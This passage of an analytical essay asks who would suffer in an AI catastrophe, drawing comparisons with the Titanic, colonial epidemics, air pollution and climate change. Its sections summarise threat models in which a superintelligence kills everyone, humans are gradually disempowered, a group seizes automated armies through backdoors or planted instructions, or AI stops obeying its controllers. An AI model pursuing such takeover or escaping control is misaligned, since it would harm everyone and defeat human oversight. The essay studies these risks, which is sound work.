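In the mild disaster, the poor country does worse even with half the exposure. In the severe one, its lower exposure means it does no worse than the rich country, and in the last it does better. The figures are invented, and a hazard that spread by itself would soon raise exposure to 100% everywhere. But they show why we can't assume that a fivefold gap in ordinary disasters would hold in an extreme one.

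Another limit of the causal argument is that it applies only when somebody chooses where the danger goes and the danger stays there, as when people test things on the powerless or site hazards near them. Today's AI harms mostly fit that description, since a company or agency is using a tool on somebody else. If people lost control of a system, nobody would be directing it, so those who suffered might not be the same people who are harmed today. Weak regulation might still determine where somebody first tried out the dangerous system. The harm would then begin among people who couldn't refuse it, but it could spread beyond them if nobody could contain it.

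### The word "humanity"

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, has argued that the way people talk about extinction is unfair. In the interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she names low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among the people AI systems already threaten. She argues that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. After Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, Whittaker told Fast Company that she found the remark stunning.

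Talk of "humanity" can also hide who is causing the danger, as Malm and Hornborg complained about climate change. A sentence such as "AI could destroy humanity" mentions no company, investor or government. Gebru and colleagues objected in 2023 that accountability belongs to the builders of AI systems, not to the systems. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Whittaker and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff argue that stories of an AI takeover draw attention away from the economic and computing power that companies are accumulating.

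The philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future. Jecker and colleagues object that the people who claim to take everyone's perspective are unusually alike. They quote a description in Time of the typical effective altruist as a university-educated white man in his twenties from North America or Europe. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that the United States and Britain produced more than a third of them and no African or South American country was represented. In *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, Mollema (2024) goes further and treats the spread of AI as a form of colonialism that imposes Western values on poorer countries as if they were universal. He takes his remedy, the removal of political and intellectual borders, from the Cameroonian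 philosopher Achille Mbembe.

Jecker and colleagues want to keep the idea of a shared humanity. They point to strands of African philosophy in which past, present and future generations belong to one community, and to the ethic of ubuntu, which they read as permitting some partiality toward people alive now. Someone who thinks of descendants as family still has a strong reason to fear extinction, but protecting those descendants could not so easily justify sacrificing the living.

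The best answer to the complaint about causes is that a few people can create a danger that reaches everyone. The sentence "A handful of companies may kill all of us" includes both the culprits and the victims. Yudkowsky and Soares write in much the same way in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the word "humanity" hides the companies, the remedy is to name them. Whittaker's argument is a good reason to act on threats to the poor now, but it doesn't make a threat to everyone any less likely or serious. Most of the people killed in an extinction would have little power or money.

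A group's narrowness also doesn't make its forecast false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey to answer the suspicion that companies invented the danger. The survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is decent evidence against a corporate plot, but a much weaker answer to Jecker and colleagues, because people who present papers at AI conferences don't represent humanity as a whole either.

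### Peoples whose world has already ended

Indigenous and postcolonial writers question whether extinction would be the first threat of its kind. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), observes that what many other people dread about climate change has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism. Their ecosystems collapsed, governments forced them to move, and their cultures broke down. In the 1830s the United States drove most of the Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to the plains west of the Mississippi. Whyte suggests that some Indigenous people now live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia.

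Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury apply this to research on existential risk in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020). They argue that people who write about the end of the world tend to mean the end of one particular world, which white Westerners built and dominate, and to picture its loss as the loss of everything. Saving that world could then mean preserving an order that destroyed other people's worlds.

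The colonial history behind this argument is also the strongest evidence that a very large catastrophe can be very unequal. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million Indigenous people died in the Americas in the century or so after Columbus arrived. That was around 90% of the population there and roughly a tenth of everyone alive, enough to meet the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Nearly all the deaths were in the Americas, while Europeans gained land and silver. Diseases that nobody had aimed at anyone caused many of the deaths, which shows that a hazard can fall overwhelmingly on one group even when nobody directs it at them.

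The argument does not refute the view that AI threatens everyone, but it changes what people who hold that view can claim. AI could still be the first technology to kill every human being. If "existential" means the permanent loss of everything a people lived by, however, there were existential threats before AI, and a laboratory head who calls the danger unprecedented is wrong. The Potawatomi survived removal, and their descendants are still working to keep their language alive. Human extinction would kill those descendants too, so peoples who have already suffered such a loss have as much reason as anyone to prevent it.

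## The case that it depends on the kind of catastrophe

People who hold the conditional view think "Who would suffer in an AI catastrophe?" is too vague to answer. It is like asking who suffers from bad weather, when a heatwave kills old people in top-floor flats and hail ruins farmers. The deaths that followed Columbus's arrival in 1492 were almost all in the Americas, whereas a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear would kill people on both sides of the Atlantic. People who hold the conditional view see no need to pick either as the pattern for AI.

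### One blow or many

Writers on existential risk have usually pictured a single overwhelming event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She illustrates it mainly with a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, whose only goal is to make paper clips, uses up the Earth and everyone on it to make more of them. She contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

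Her example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2035. Forged video has become so good that people can hardly tell what is real. Criminals steal identities through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, governments of every kind run mass surveillance, and deceptive AI-made financial products unsettle markets, especially in already weak economies. A society could survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

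Kasirzadeh was writing about how a catastrophe would unfold, but her scenario also suggests who it would harm. Its early harms, such as surveillance and discriminatory profiling, are the ones Gebru and Whittaker describe, and mostly hurt people with little power. The wars and collapse at the end could harm almost anyone. So the same catastrophe could fit the concentration view at first and the universal view by the end.

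The two hypotheses also differ in how much of the world AI can reach. In a decisive catastrophe, the superintelligence has access to every critical system, including power grids, factories and supply chains, whereas in an accumulative one only some systems depend on AI. Rich countries could then be in more danger at first, because their banks and hospitals probably rely on AI the most. A farming district that has never had reliable electricity loses little in a blackout, though it may suffer later when it needs imported fertiliser or medicine.

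Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as ours, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show that disruption spreads worldwide, but the world's economies recovered from it. The least certain part of the hypothesis is therefore whether a collapse would be irreversible, and this matters a lot for how the harm is distributed. If people can rebuild, survivors with savings, land or a functioning government will recover first.

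Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had already linked today's AI to extinction without assuming that anyone builds AGI. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that AI is already such a factor. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could discourage cooperation and tempt both sides to skip safety precautions. Technology companies have become hard for governments to regulate, and facial recognition gives states more power over their citizens.

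If AI can make other catastrophes more likely, its direct and indirect harms can fall on different people. An AI surveillance camera harms the protester it identifies. A nuclear war made more likely by an AI arms race would also kill people who had never been near such a camera, including some who had profited from selling the cameras.

### Losing influence when nobody needs you

The best-developed accumulative scenario since then is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need people to staff the police.

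Suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep relying on people then lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend, and markets respond less to what they want. Taxes come from AI profits, so governments have less reason to keep voters educated or content. Companies use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on automation. All of this could happen even if nobody planned it and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

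Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little influence over the direction of the economy or the state. Their cultural parallel is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within the surrounding countries. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

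Kulveit and colleagues expect necessities to become unaffordable gradually and unevenly, so some people would lose out before others, even though the endpoint, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, seems to support the universal view. People who have only their wages would probably suffer first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who have AI helping them. A translator without a good AI system would then lose work to a translator with one, years before both lost it to a machine. Geoffrey Hinton, whose dismissal of Gebru's concerns had stunned Whittaker, expects something similar about work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him predicting that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers".

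*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. Colonial empires were brutal, but they needed the labour of the people they ruled. An economy run by AGI might not need the labour or markets of poorer countries, which would then move "from exploitation to exclusion". Those countries' elites, who have capital and connections abroad, would probably keep their place in the world economy. The argument is incomplete, because a country that richer economies don't need can still grow its own food and trade with its neighbours. Exclusion becomes deadly if richer economies also buy up the land and energy that its people live on, the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

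People who own shares in AI companies would hold out much longer, perhaps for decades. An investor with $300,000 a year in dividends who spends $30,000 on food and fuel can pay five times as much for both and still have half the income left. But wealth wouldn't protect shareholders permanently, because dividends are only worth something while courts enforce property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect courts, police and legislatures to depend on people less and less too.

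Countries that live on oil suggest what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly well off. The Gulf states better show that a government with its own income can keep citizens comfortable while giving them little say, and treat migrant labourers, whose loyalty it doesn't need, much worse. That resembles relative disempowerment, with the comfort going to citizens.

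Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe a society sliding towards disaster, in which every feedback makes things worse and people seldom notice, organise and reverse the trend. History is full of such reversals, and Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

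The objection shows that gradual disempowerment is far from inevitable, but it is less reassuring about who would win the conflict. Workers have often won concessions by striking, and a strike works only while the employer needs them. To protect people without wealth, resistance probably has to come before AI can replace them. After that, the people best able to resist would be those who own something still valuable in the AI economy.

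### Seizures of power

In a coup, a small group uses AI to take control quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the group could take over an automated army through political subversion, a hidden backdoor, instructions planted by an insider, or a cyberattack. A human army is harder to take over because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues count such refusals among the oldest limits on rulers.

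A group could also gain power by growing faster than everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth keeps speeding up, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if all the competitors follow the same path. Suppose one country is always a year ahead of another. If economies double every twenty years, the leader's economy is about 3.5% larger. If AI shortened the doubling time to one year, the same lead would make it twice as large, and at six months it would be four times as large. The follower could then be too weak to resist the leader.

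A coup would probably hurt powerful people before the poor, because usurpers have most to fear from those who could stop them, such as judges, generals, newspaper owners and rival billionaires. A farmer might notice nothing for months. Wealth can put a person in more danger in this case, while being useful or loyal to the new rulers offers protection. The poor could still lose more in the long run if the new government stopped spending money on people it no longer needed.

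*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating every concentration of power as a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power would become harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. A company that dominates the AI market under working courts and competitive elections doesn't meet that test, though it might if its systems also ran the police and the courts.

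The new rulers might not be safe either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control at once. It cites a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the AI models that businesses used through programming interfaces, so a fault in one could affect many customers at the same time. A dictator who had replaced the army with AI would be similarly vulnerable. If the AI stopped obeying, the coup would turn into a loss of control, and the dictator would be no safer than anyone else.

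### When privilege helps

Rich people in a disaster can buy distance, shelter, information and defenders, but these work only under four conditions. They need time to react, because money in a bank doesn't help in the first few minutes. There has to be a defence they can buy, and a place the hazard doesn't reach. Institutions also have to survive to accept the money, keep order and decide who gets a hospital bed. These institutions widen the gap between rich and poor if they ration help by price or rank, but can narrow it if they ration by need.

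The sinkings of two ocean liners show how much these conditions can matter. The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912 and took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink. A German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania in May 1915, and it sank in 18 minutes. The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared who survived. Jeffrey Kluger described their study in Time magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*. The ships suited the comparison because, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, they carried similar mixes of passengers, some people on each never got into a lifeboat, and both captains ordered that women and children go first.

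The Titanic survival rates by class below come from Bowdoin College's *Disproportionate Devastation*, and the Lusitania rates come from the passenger lists at rmslusitania.info.

| | Titanic | Lusitania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to sink | 2 hours 40 minutes | 18 minutes |
| First class | 62% | 39% |
| Second class | 41% | 38% |
| Third class | 25% | 36% |

On the Titanic, first-class passengers were about two and a half times as likely to survive as third-class passengers, while on the Lusitania class made almost no difference. Frey, Savage and Torgler also adjusted for age, sex and family, and compared passengers with third-class passengers aged 35 or over without children. First-class passengers' chance of survival was 43.9 percentage points higher than this group's on the Titanic and 11.5 points lower on the Lusitania. Because the unadjusted survival rates on the Lusitania put first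 class slightly ahead, it is safer to conclude that a first-class ticket didn't help there than that first class did worst, as people have reported based on the second figure.

All four conditions held to some degree on the Titanic. There was time to act. Torgler explained in The Herald's *Women and children first?* that first-class passengers had better information about the danger and that the lifeboats were close to their cabins. A lifeboat was a place the hazard didn't reach, and officers controlled who got in. On the Lusitania there was hardly any time, and the crew couldn't launch all the boats because the ship was leaning to one side.

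The Lusitania's faster sinking didn't make survival fair, since a disaster that cancels one advantage may reward another. Men aged 16 to 35 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to survive on the Titanic but 7.9 points more likely to on the Lusitania, probably because strength and speed mattered more when the ship sank quickly.

Two ships are also a very small sample, and they differed in more than speed. Kluger notes that the Lusitania's passengers were travelling in wartime and knew what had happened to the Titanic, and that a torpedo is more likely to cause panic than the slow grinding of an iceberg. Elinder and Erixson (2012) raise a bigger problem in *Every man for himself*, which finds the Titanic unrepresentative of 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. In the 16 wrecks that nobody had studied before, 17.8% of women survived,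 compared with 34.5% of men. Women did no better when a ship sank slowly, which contradicts the idea that good manners return if people have time.

That test concerned sex, not class, so it doesn't show whether time helps the rich. But it weakens any general law drawn from the Titanic. Elinder and Erixson also found that crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Crews know the ship, often have emergency training and usually hear about the danger first. In an AI disaster, the nearest equivalent might be a laboratory's engineers, who could have a better chance of surviving than much richer people.

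### The routes compared

Existing classifications of AI catastrophes do little to show who gets hurt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of catastrophe by seven properties, including whether somebody intends the harm and whether it spills over onto outsiders. None of the seven distinguishes rich victims from poor ones. The table below instead applies the four conditions to the main routes to catastrophe. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, and unusual ones could differ.

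| Route | Time to react | Defence for sale | Places out of reach | Institutions that ration help | How far privilege protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Little before, days after | Generators, stored food | Yes | Mostly working | A lot |
| Engineered pathogen | Days to months | Isolation, perhaps drugs | A few, for a while | Under strain | A lot if it spreads slowly, little if it spreads unseen |
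| Accumulating crises, then collapse | Years before the collapse | Yes, until the collapse | Fewer as wars spread | Working, then failing | A lot early, little late |
| Seizure of power | Perhaps very little | Loyalty more than money | Other countries, perhaps | Working for the rulers | Only people the rulers favour |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years or decades | Shares, land | Fewer over time | Working, but needing people less | A lot for a long time, perhaps not for ever |
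| Sudden loss of control to a superintelligence | Little or none | None that works | None | None | Hardly at all |

Of these catastrophes, an engineered pandemic is the hardest to classify as a risk to everyone or mainly to the disadvantaged. Past pandemics have mostly been worse for the poor, but someone could design a virus that people spread for a long time without symptoms. It might then reach the households of people who could afford to isolate before anyone knew to do so. The richest might even catch it first, because they fly more.

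The last row is based on an AI as powerful as the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If it were weaker, governments might have weeks to respond, and some regions might keep it out. Several entries would then change from "none" to "some", and privilege would matter again. Much of the disagreement between the universal and concentration views is about which row AI belongs in.

### Why people who agree on the mechanisms disagree on the total

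Even if every row is correct, whether AI risk as a whole is unequal depends on how likely each row's catastrophe is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity is divided into a poorer and a richer half of 4 billion people each, and an AI disaster with a 5% chance of happening would kill 60 million people in the poorer half and 20 million in the richer half. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 3 million expected deaths in the poorer half and 1 million in the richer half, a ratio of three to one.

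Now add a separate chance that AI kills everybody. A 1% chance of extinction adds 40 million expected deaths to each half.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths, poorer half | Expected deaths, richer half | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 million | 1 million | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 3.4 million | 1.4 million | 2.4 |
| 0.05% | 5 million | 3 million | 1.7 |
| 1% | 43 million | 41 million | 1.05 |

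If the chance of extinction is 1%, the total risk is almost equal. If it is 0.01%, the risk is still very unequal, even though each disaster works the same way and kills the same people in both cases. Extinction accounts for half of all expected deaths when its probability is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Many of the AI researchers in the survey that Alexander cites put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, while critics such as Khlaaf consider extinction claims unsubstantiated. People who disagree this much about the probability will disagree about the total risk even if they agree on everything else, and there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the probability.

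The two sides may also be counting different things. With a 1% chance of extinction, about 95% of the expected deaths come from the disaster that spares nobody, which seems to support the universal view. But in the same invented world, the unequal disaster is five times as likely, so an AI disaster, if one happened, would probably kill three poor people for every rich one. The gap between the poorer and richer halves is also 2 million expected deaths in every row of the table, so inequality nearly vanishes when measured as a ratio but stays the same when measured as a difference.

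Counting deaths leaves out some of the routes. Gradual disempowerment might kill nobody for decades while taking away most people's income and influence, and a coup could be bloodless. Someone who cares about those losses will see much more inequality in AI risk than the table shows, even with the same probabilities.

The table also treats the two disasters as unrelated. Kasirzadeh would dispute that, as would Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Suppose there is no separate risk of extinction, but one in ten of the unequal disasters sets off a collapse that kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then 0.5%, and the expected deaths are 22.7 million in the poorer half and 20.9 million in the richer. So a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still conclude that the rich are in nearly as much danger as the poor, because a disaster that starts among the poor might spread to the rich.

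## Who is harmed by air pollution and climate change

When Ulrich Beck called smog democratic, nobody could say how much of it people in each neighbourhood were breathing. Researchers can now estimate this for fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5). Engines, factories, farms, stoves and fires produce these particles, which are small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. Researchers combine satellite images, ground monitor readings and models of how air moves to estimate how many micrograms of PM2.5 a cubic metre of air contains, often for every square kilometre of a country. The World Health Organization considers a yearly average above 5 micrograms per cubic metre unsafe.

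### Cleaner air, same ranking

Colmer, Hardman and colleagues (2020), in *Disparities in PM2.5 air pollution in the United States*, matched 36 years of PM2.5 estimates, at about 8.6 million points, to census data on roughly 65,000 neighbourhoods. They found that pollution fell by about 70% between 1981 and 2016, and that the gap between neighbourhoods at the 90th and 10th percentiles of pollution fell from 15.66 to 4.16 micrograms per cubic metre. But the ranking of neighbourhoods hardly changed. The most polluted in 1981 were still the most polluted in 2016, and disadvantaged communities had worse air throughout.

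The absolute gap in exposure can shrink while the relative gap persists, because pollution fell by a similar percentage almost everywhere. If one street goes from 30 micrograms to 9 and another from 20 to 6, the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 3, but people on the first street still breathe 50% more pollution. For health, the shrinking gap matters more. Bekbulat, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PM2.5 air pollution inequities in the US by sector and state*, point out that differences in the risk of death follow absolute differences in exposure, so people on the dirtier street gained the most. Colmer's group replies that fairness depends on how people fare relative to one another, and that the same people still breathe the most polluted air.

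The gap between Black and White Americans followed the same pattern. Colmer, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Changing Nature of Pollution, Income, and Environmental Inequality*, linked tax records to pollution maps. In 1984 the median Black household was exposed to 2.48 micrograms more pollution than the median White household, and by 2015 the difference had fallen to 0.84 micrograms. In both years, though, the median Black household's air was dirtier than that of about 72% of White households.

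Many kinds of polluter contribute to racial differences in exposure to fine particles in the United States. Tessum, Paolella and colleagues (2021), in *PM2.5 polluters disproportionately and systemically affect people of color*, modelled where particles went from all 5,434 types of source in the 2014 federal emissions inventory. Average exposure was 5.9 micrograms per cubic metre for White people, 7.4 for people of colour and 7.9 for Black people. Three-quarters of the exposure of people of colour came from types of source that affected them more than average. Only coal power stations and farming affected White people substantially more than average. The model covers outdoor air where people live, so it leaves out what they breathe at work.

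### Income explains little of the American gap

Income differences do not explain most of these racial gaps. Tessum and colleagues found that the difference in exposure between people of colour and White people was 2.4 times as large as the range between richer and poorer people of colour. Bekbulat and colleagues found that in the typical state in 2019, Black residents' exposure to industrial particles was about 12% above the state average, while low-income residents' exposure was about 0.5% above it.

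Colmer, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Income, Wealth, and Environmental Inequality in the United States*, also tested whether people breathe cleaner air after receiving more money. They used tax records to identify people who had received a one-off windfall, most likely from a lottery, and followed them for five years. An average windfall of $90,000 lowered a person's exposure by only 0.04 micrograms. They calculate that giving Black and White Americans the same median income would close about a tenth of the gap in exposure between them. Studies that compare neighbourhoods find a stronger link with income, partly because a neighbourhood's median income is a poor measure of any one resident's income. Using neighbourhood medians instead of individual incomes made the estimated effect almost three times as large.

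For fine particles, Beck's slogan is therefore nearly right when comparing rich and poor Americans, but wrong when comparing White and Black Americans. A study of income alone would have missed most of this inequality.

### How pollution and people end up in the same place

Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2019), in *Environmental Justice*, consider four explanations for why disadvantaged people are exposed to more pollution. Firms may build where disadvantaged people already live. People with little money may move towards pollution because housing there is cheap. Firms and residents may in effect bargain, so that plants go where people will accept the least compensation. Or governments may make and enforce rules in a discriminatory way. Banzhaf and colleagues think it is still unclear how much weight each deserves.

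A present-day map can't show whether plants were built in poor neighbourhoods or poor people moved in afterwards, since it shows poor people beside a plant either way. Researchers have to find out who lived there before the plant opened. Mohai and Saha (2015) did this for hazardous-waste sites across the United States in *Which came first, people or pollution?* They concluded that today's pattern is best explained by racial discrimination and by companies choosing places where they expected the least resistance. In the University of Michigan's *Targeting minority, low-income neighborhoods for hazardous waste sites*, Mohai added that neighbourhoods already in transition may attract such sites, whereas the older explanation was that the sites attract poor people.

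In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, Currie, Voorheis and Walker linked census responses to a one-kilometre pollution grid. They found that the gap in particulate exposure between Black and White Americans fell by 1.02 micrograms between 2000 and 2015. They calculated that it would have fallen by 0.89 micrograms even if everyone had stayed at their 2000 address, so moving house accounts for about 13% of the improvement.

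Much of the rest came from regulation. In 2005 the federal government began enforcing limits on PM2.5 under the Clean Air Act, and places above the limit had to reduce their pollution. Currie and colleagues compared these places with others that already met the limit. Pollution followed similar trends in both groups until 2005, then fell by about 8% more in the regulated places, or roughly half that in a stricter comparison within states. Between 2005 and 2015 the racial gap narrowed by 0.59 micrograms. They estimate that it would have narrowed by 0.23 without the new limits, so the limits account for about 60% of the change.

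The limits applied wherever the air was dirtiest, regardless of who lived there, and Black Americans were more likely to live in those places. This is strong evidence that an unequal hazard can become less unequal without incomes first being made equal. But the gains were partly reversed because White people moved into the places that had improved most. Results also varied by city. *Redlining, Community Wealth, and Air Pollution* (2026) compares neighbourhoods that federal maps of the 1930s had graded best and worst. From 2000 to 2016, the gap between them in nitrogen dioxide, a gas produced by traffic and other burning, shrank in Detroit, stayed about the same in Boston and grew in Nashville.

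Unequal enforcement is harder to study because regulators know least about the places they don't monitor. Fewer than a fifth of American counties have an official monitor for fine particles. *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors* (2025) explains that a monitor's location affects who benefits from enforcement. Currie and colleagues found no clear sign of unequal enforcement within regulated counties. Black residents' air in those counties improved slightly less than White residents', but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

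### The world's dirtiest air is not over its poorest people

*Global air pollution exposure and poverty* (Rentschler and Leonova, 2023) combined maps of pollution and population with poverty surveys and found that 7.3 billion people, or 94% of humanity, breathed air more polluted than the World Health Organization's guideline allows. The share was about the same among the poorest. About 768 million people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and 716 million of them (93%) breathed unsafe air.

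The figures for air above 35 micrograms, a level that raises death rates by about 24%, are more informative. Each row of the table counts everyone below that poverty line, including the people in the rows above.

| Living on less than | Number of people | Share breathing air above 35 micrograms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.90 a day | 768 million | 36% |
| $3.20 a day | 1.85 billion | 51% |
| $5.50 a day | 3.03 billion | 52% |
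| Everyone | 7.7 billion | 36% |

People in extreme poverty are no more likely than the average person to live in the most polluted air. The people most exposed are slightly better off and live in industrialising countries. Nearly 99% of people breathing more than 35 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre live in middle-income countries, many of them in South and East Asia. The poorest countries have fewer factories and cars, while rich ones have cleaner technology and have moved some of their dirty industry abroad. These figures leave out indoor smoke from wood and charcoal, which affects poor households more.

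Gaps in exposure to air pollution grew worldwide while they shrank inside the United States. Sager (2024), in *Global Air Quality Inequality over 2000-2020*, ranked people in 231 countries and territories by exposure to fine-particle pollution. In 2000 a person at the 90th percentile breathed 4.3 times as much as one at the 10th, and by 2020 it was 6.8 times as much. About two-thirds of this inequality would remain if every country equalised air quality within its borders. Reddington, Turnock and colleagues (2023), in *Air pollution health inequalities in a low-carbon future*, project that the gap between low- and high-income populations will still be around 30% in 2100.

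Deaths from air pollution are more unequal than exposure to it. Sager estimates that fine particles kill 121 people per million each year at the 10th percentile and 991 at the 90th, a ratio of 8.2. Part of the reason is that some people are less healthy to begin with. The standard method is to assume that a given level of pollution causes a fixed share of the deaths from certain diseases. If that share is a tenth, the same level of pollution kills 20 people per 100,000 in a country where those diseases kill 200, and 60 in a country where they kill 600. The second country might have more deaths from these diseases partly because its medical care is poorer.

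### Smoke, storms and heat

Climate change is already changing who breathes smoke. In California, pollution from ordinary sources fell between 2006 and 2018, while average wildfire smoke rose from 0.12 to 1.14 micrograms per cubic meter, much of it in areas that had been relatively clean. Gaps in exposure between advantaged and disadvantaged groups narrowed. But *The diverging role of increasing wildfire smoke to ambient PM2.5 exposure disparity* (Nguyen, Casey and colleagues, 2026) attributes between 9% and 60% of the narrowing, depending on the groups compared, to extra smoke that worsened the air for affluent or non-Hispanic people. Affluent people can avoid some of this smoke by buying air filters or leaving for a week.

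Poorer areas of Southeast Asia are exposed to more smoke from fires. *Air Pollution From Forest and Vegetation Fires in Southeast Asia* uses infant mortality as a stand-in for poverty. People breathe an average of 10.6 micrograms of fire smoke where at least 60 babies in every 1,000 die, compared with 3.5 where 20 or fewer die. The poorer areas tend to be rural and closer to the burning.

The gap in deaths from other disasters is much wider. The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts found that between 2010 and 2020, mortality from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in regions with very low vulnerability. This is probably the best single figure supporting the view that harm falls mainly on the disadvantaged, but the regions differ in poverty, government and conflict, so it can't show which of these matters most.

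Property losses, measured in dollars, are often greater in rich places than in poor ones, as in the hypothetical flood at Hillside and Riverside. Cyclone Nargis killed nearly 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008 and caused about $4 billion of damage, while Hurricane Harvey killed about 100 people in Texas in 2017 and caused about $125 billion.

Rich countries can also lose many lives, especially to heat. The hot summer of 2003 killed more than 70,000 people in Europe, most of them old. *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton et al., 2022) uses death records from 40 countries to estimate how mortality changes with temperature, and how income and a usually hot climate alter the effect. Extreme cold and extreme heat both kill, but they kill fewer people in places that are richer or used to them.

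"Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change Accounting for Adaptation Costs and Benefits" uses death records from 40 countries to project how changes in temperature will affect death rates. Under very high emissions, it projects about 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide by 2100, or 221 if nobody became richer or adapted. Counting the cost of adaptation as well as deaths, it projects a burden on Accra, in Ghana, equivalent to about 160 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people. Oslo would have fewer very cold days, and its projected benefit is equivalent to about 230 lives saved a year per 100,000. None of the 40 countries was in sub-Saharan Africa, so the forecast for Accra depends on how people elsewhere have responded to heat. Many researchers also now think the very high emissions in this scenario are unlikely.

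### Whether warming has made poor countries poorer

Warmer years tend to help the economies of cold countries and hurt those of hot countries, and most poor countries are hot. *Global warming has increased global economic inequality* (Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2019) used this relationship to simulate the past half-century without man-made warming. It estimated that warming had made the ratio of income per person between the richest and poorest countries about 25% larger than it would otherwise have been. Inequality between countries still fell over the period because countries such as China grew so fast, but by this estimate it would have fallen further without the warming.

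The size of this effect depends heavily on whether researchers assume that a hot year cuts output once, like a bad harvest, or slows growth and leaves the country permanently behind. Losses from slower growth build up over decades. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) tested 800 models of the relationship between temperature and GDP and found that the data couldn't distinguish many of them, including some in which temperature had no effect. Among the best-performing models with effects on growth, the plausible range for 2100 ran from an 84% loss of world GDP to a 359% gain. Models with one-off effects clustered around losses of 1% to 3%.

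In a more recent study, published in Nature in 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated that climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years, with the largest losses in poorer regions at low latitudes. Other economists found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected the results, and the paper was withdrawn in December 2025. Warming probably still hurts hot, poor countries more, since they have more farming and outdoor work and less air conditioning. But the 25% figure is much less certain than the IPCC's comparison of disaster deaths, which counts deaths that have already happened.

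### What a lost dollar costs

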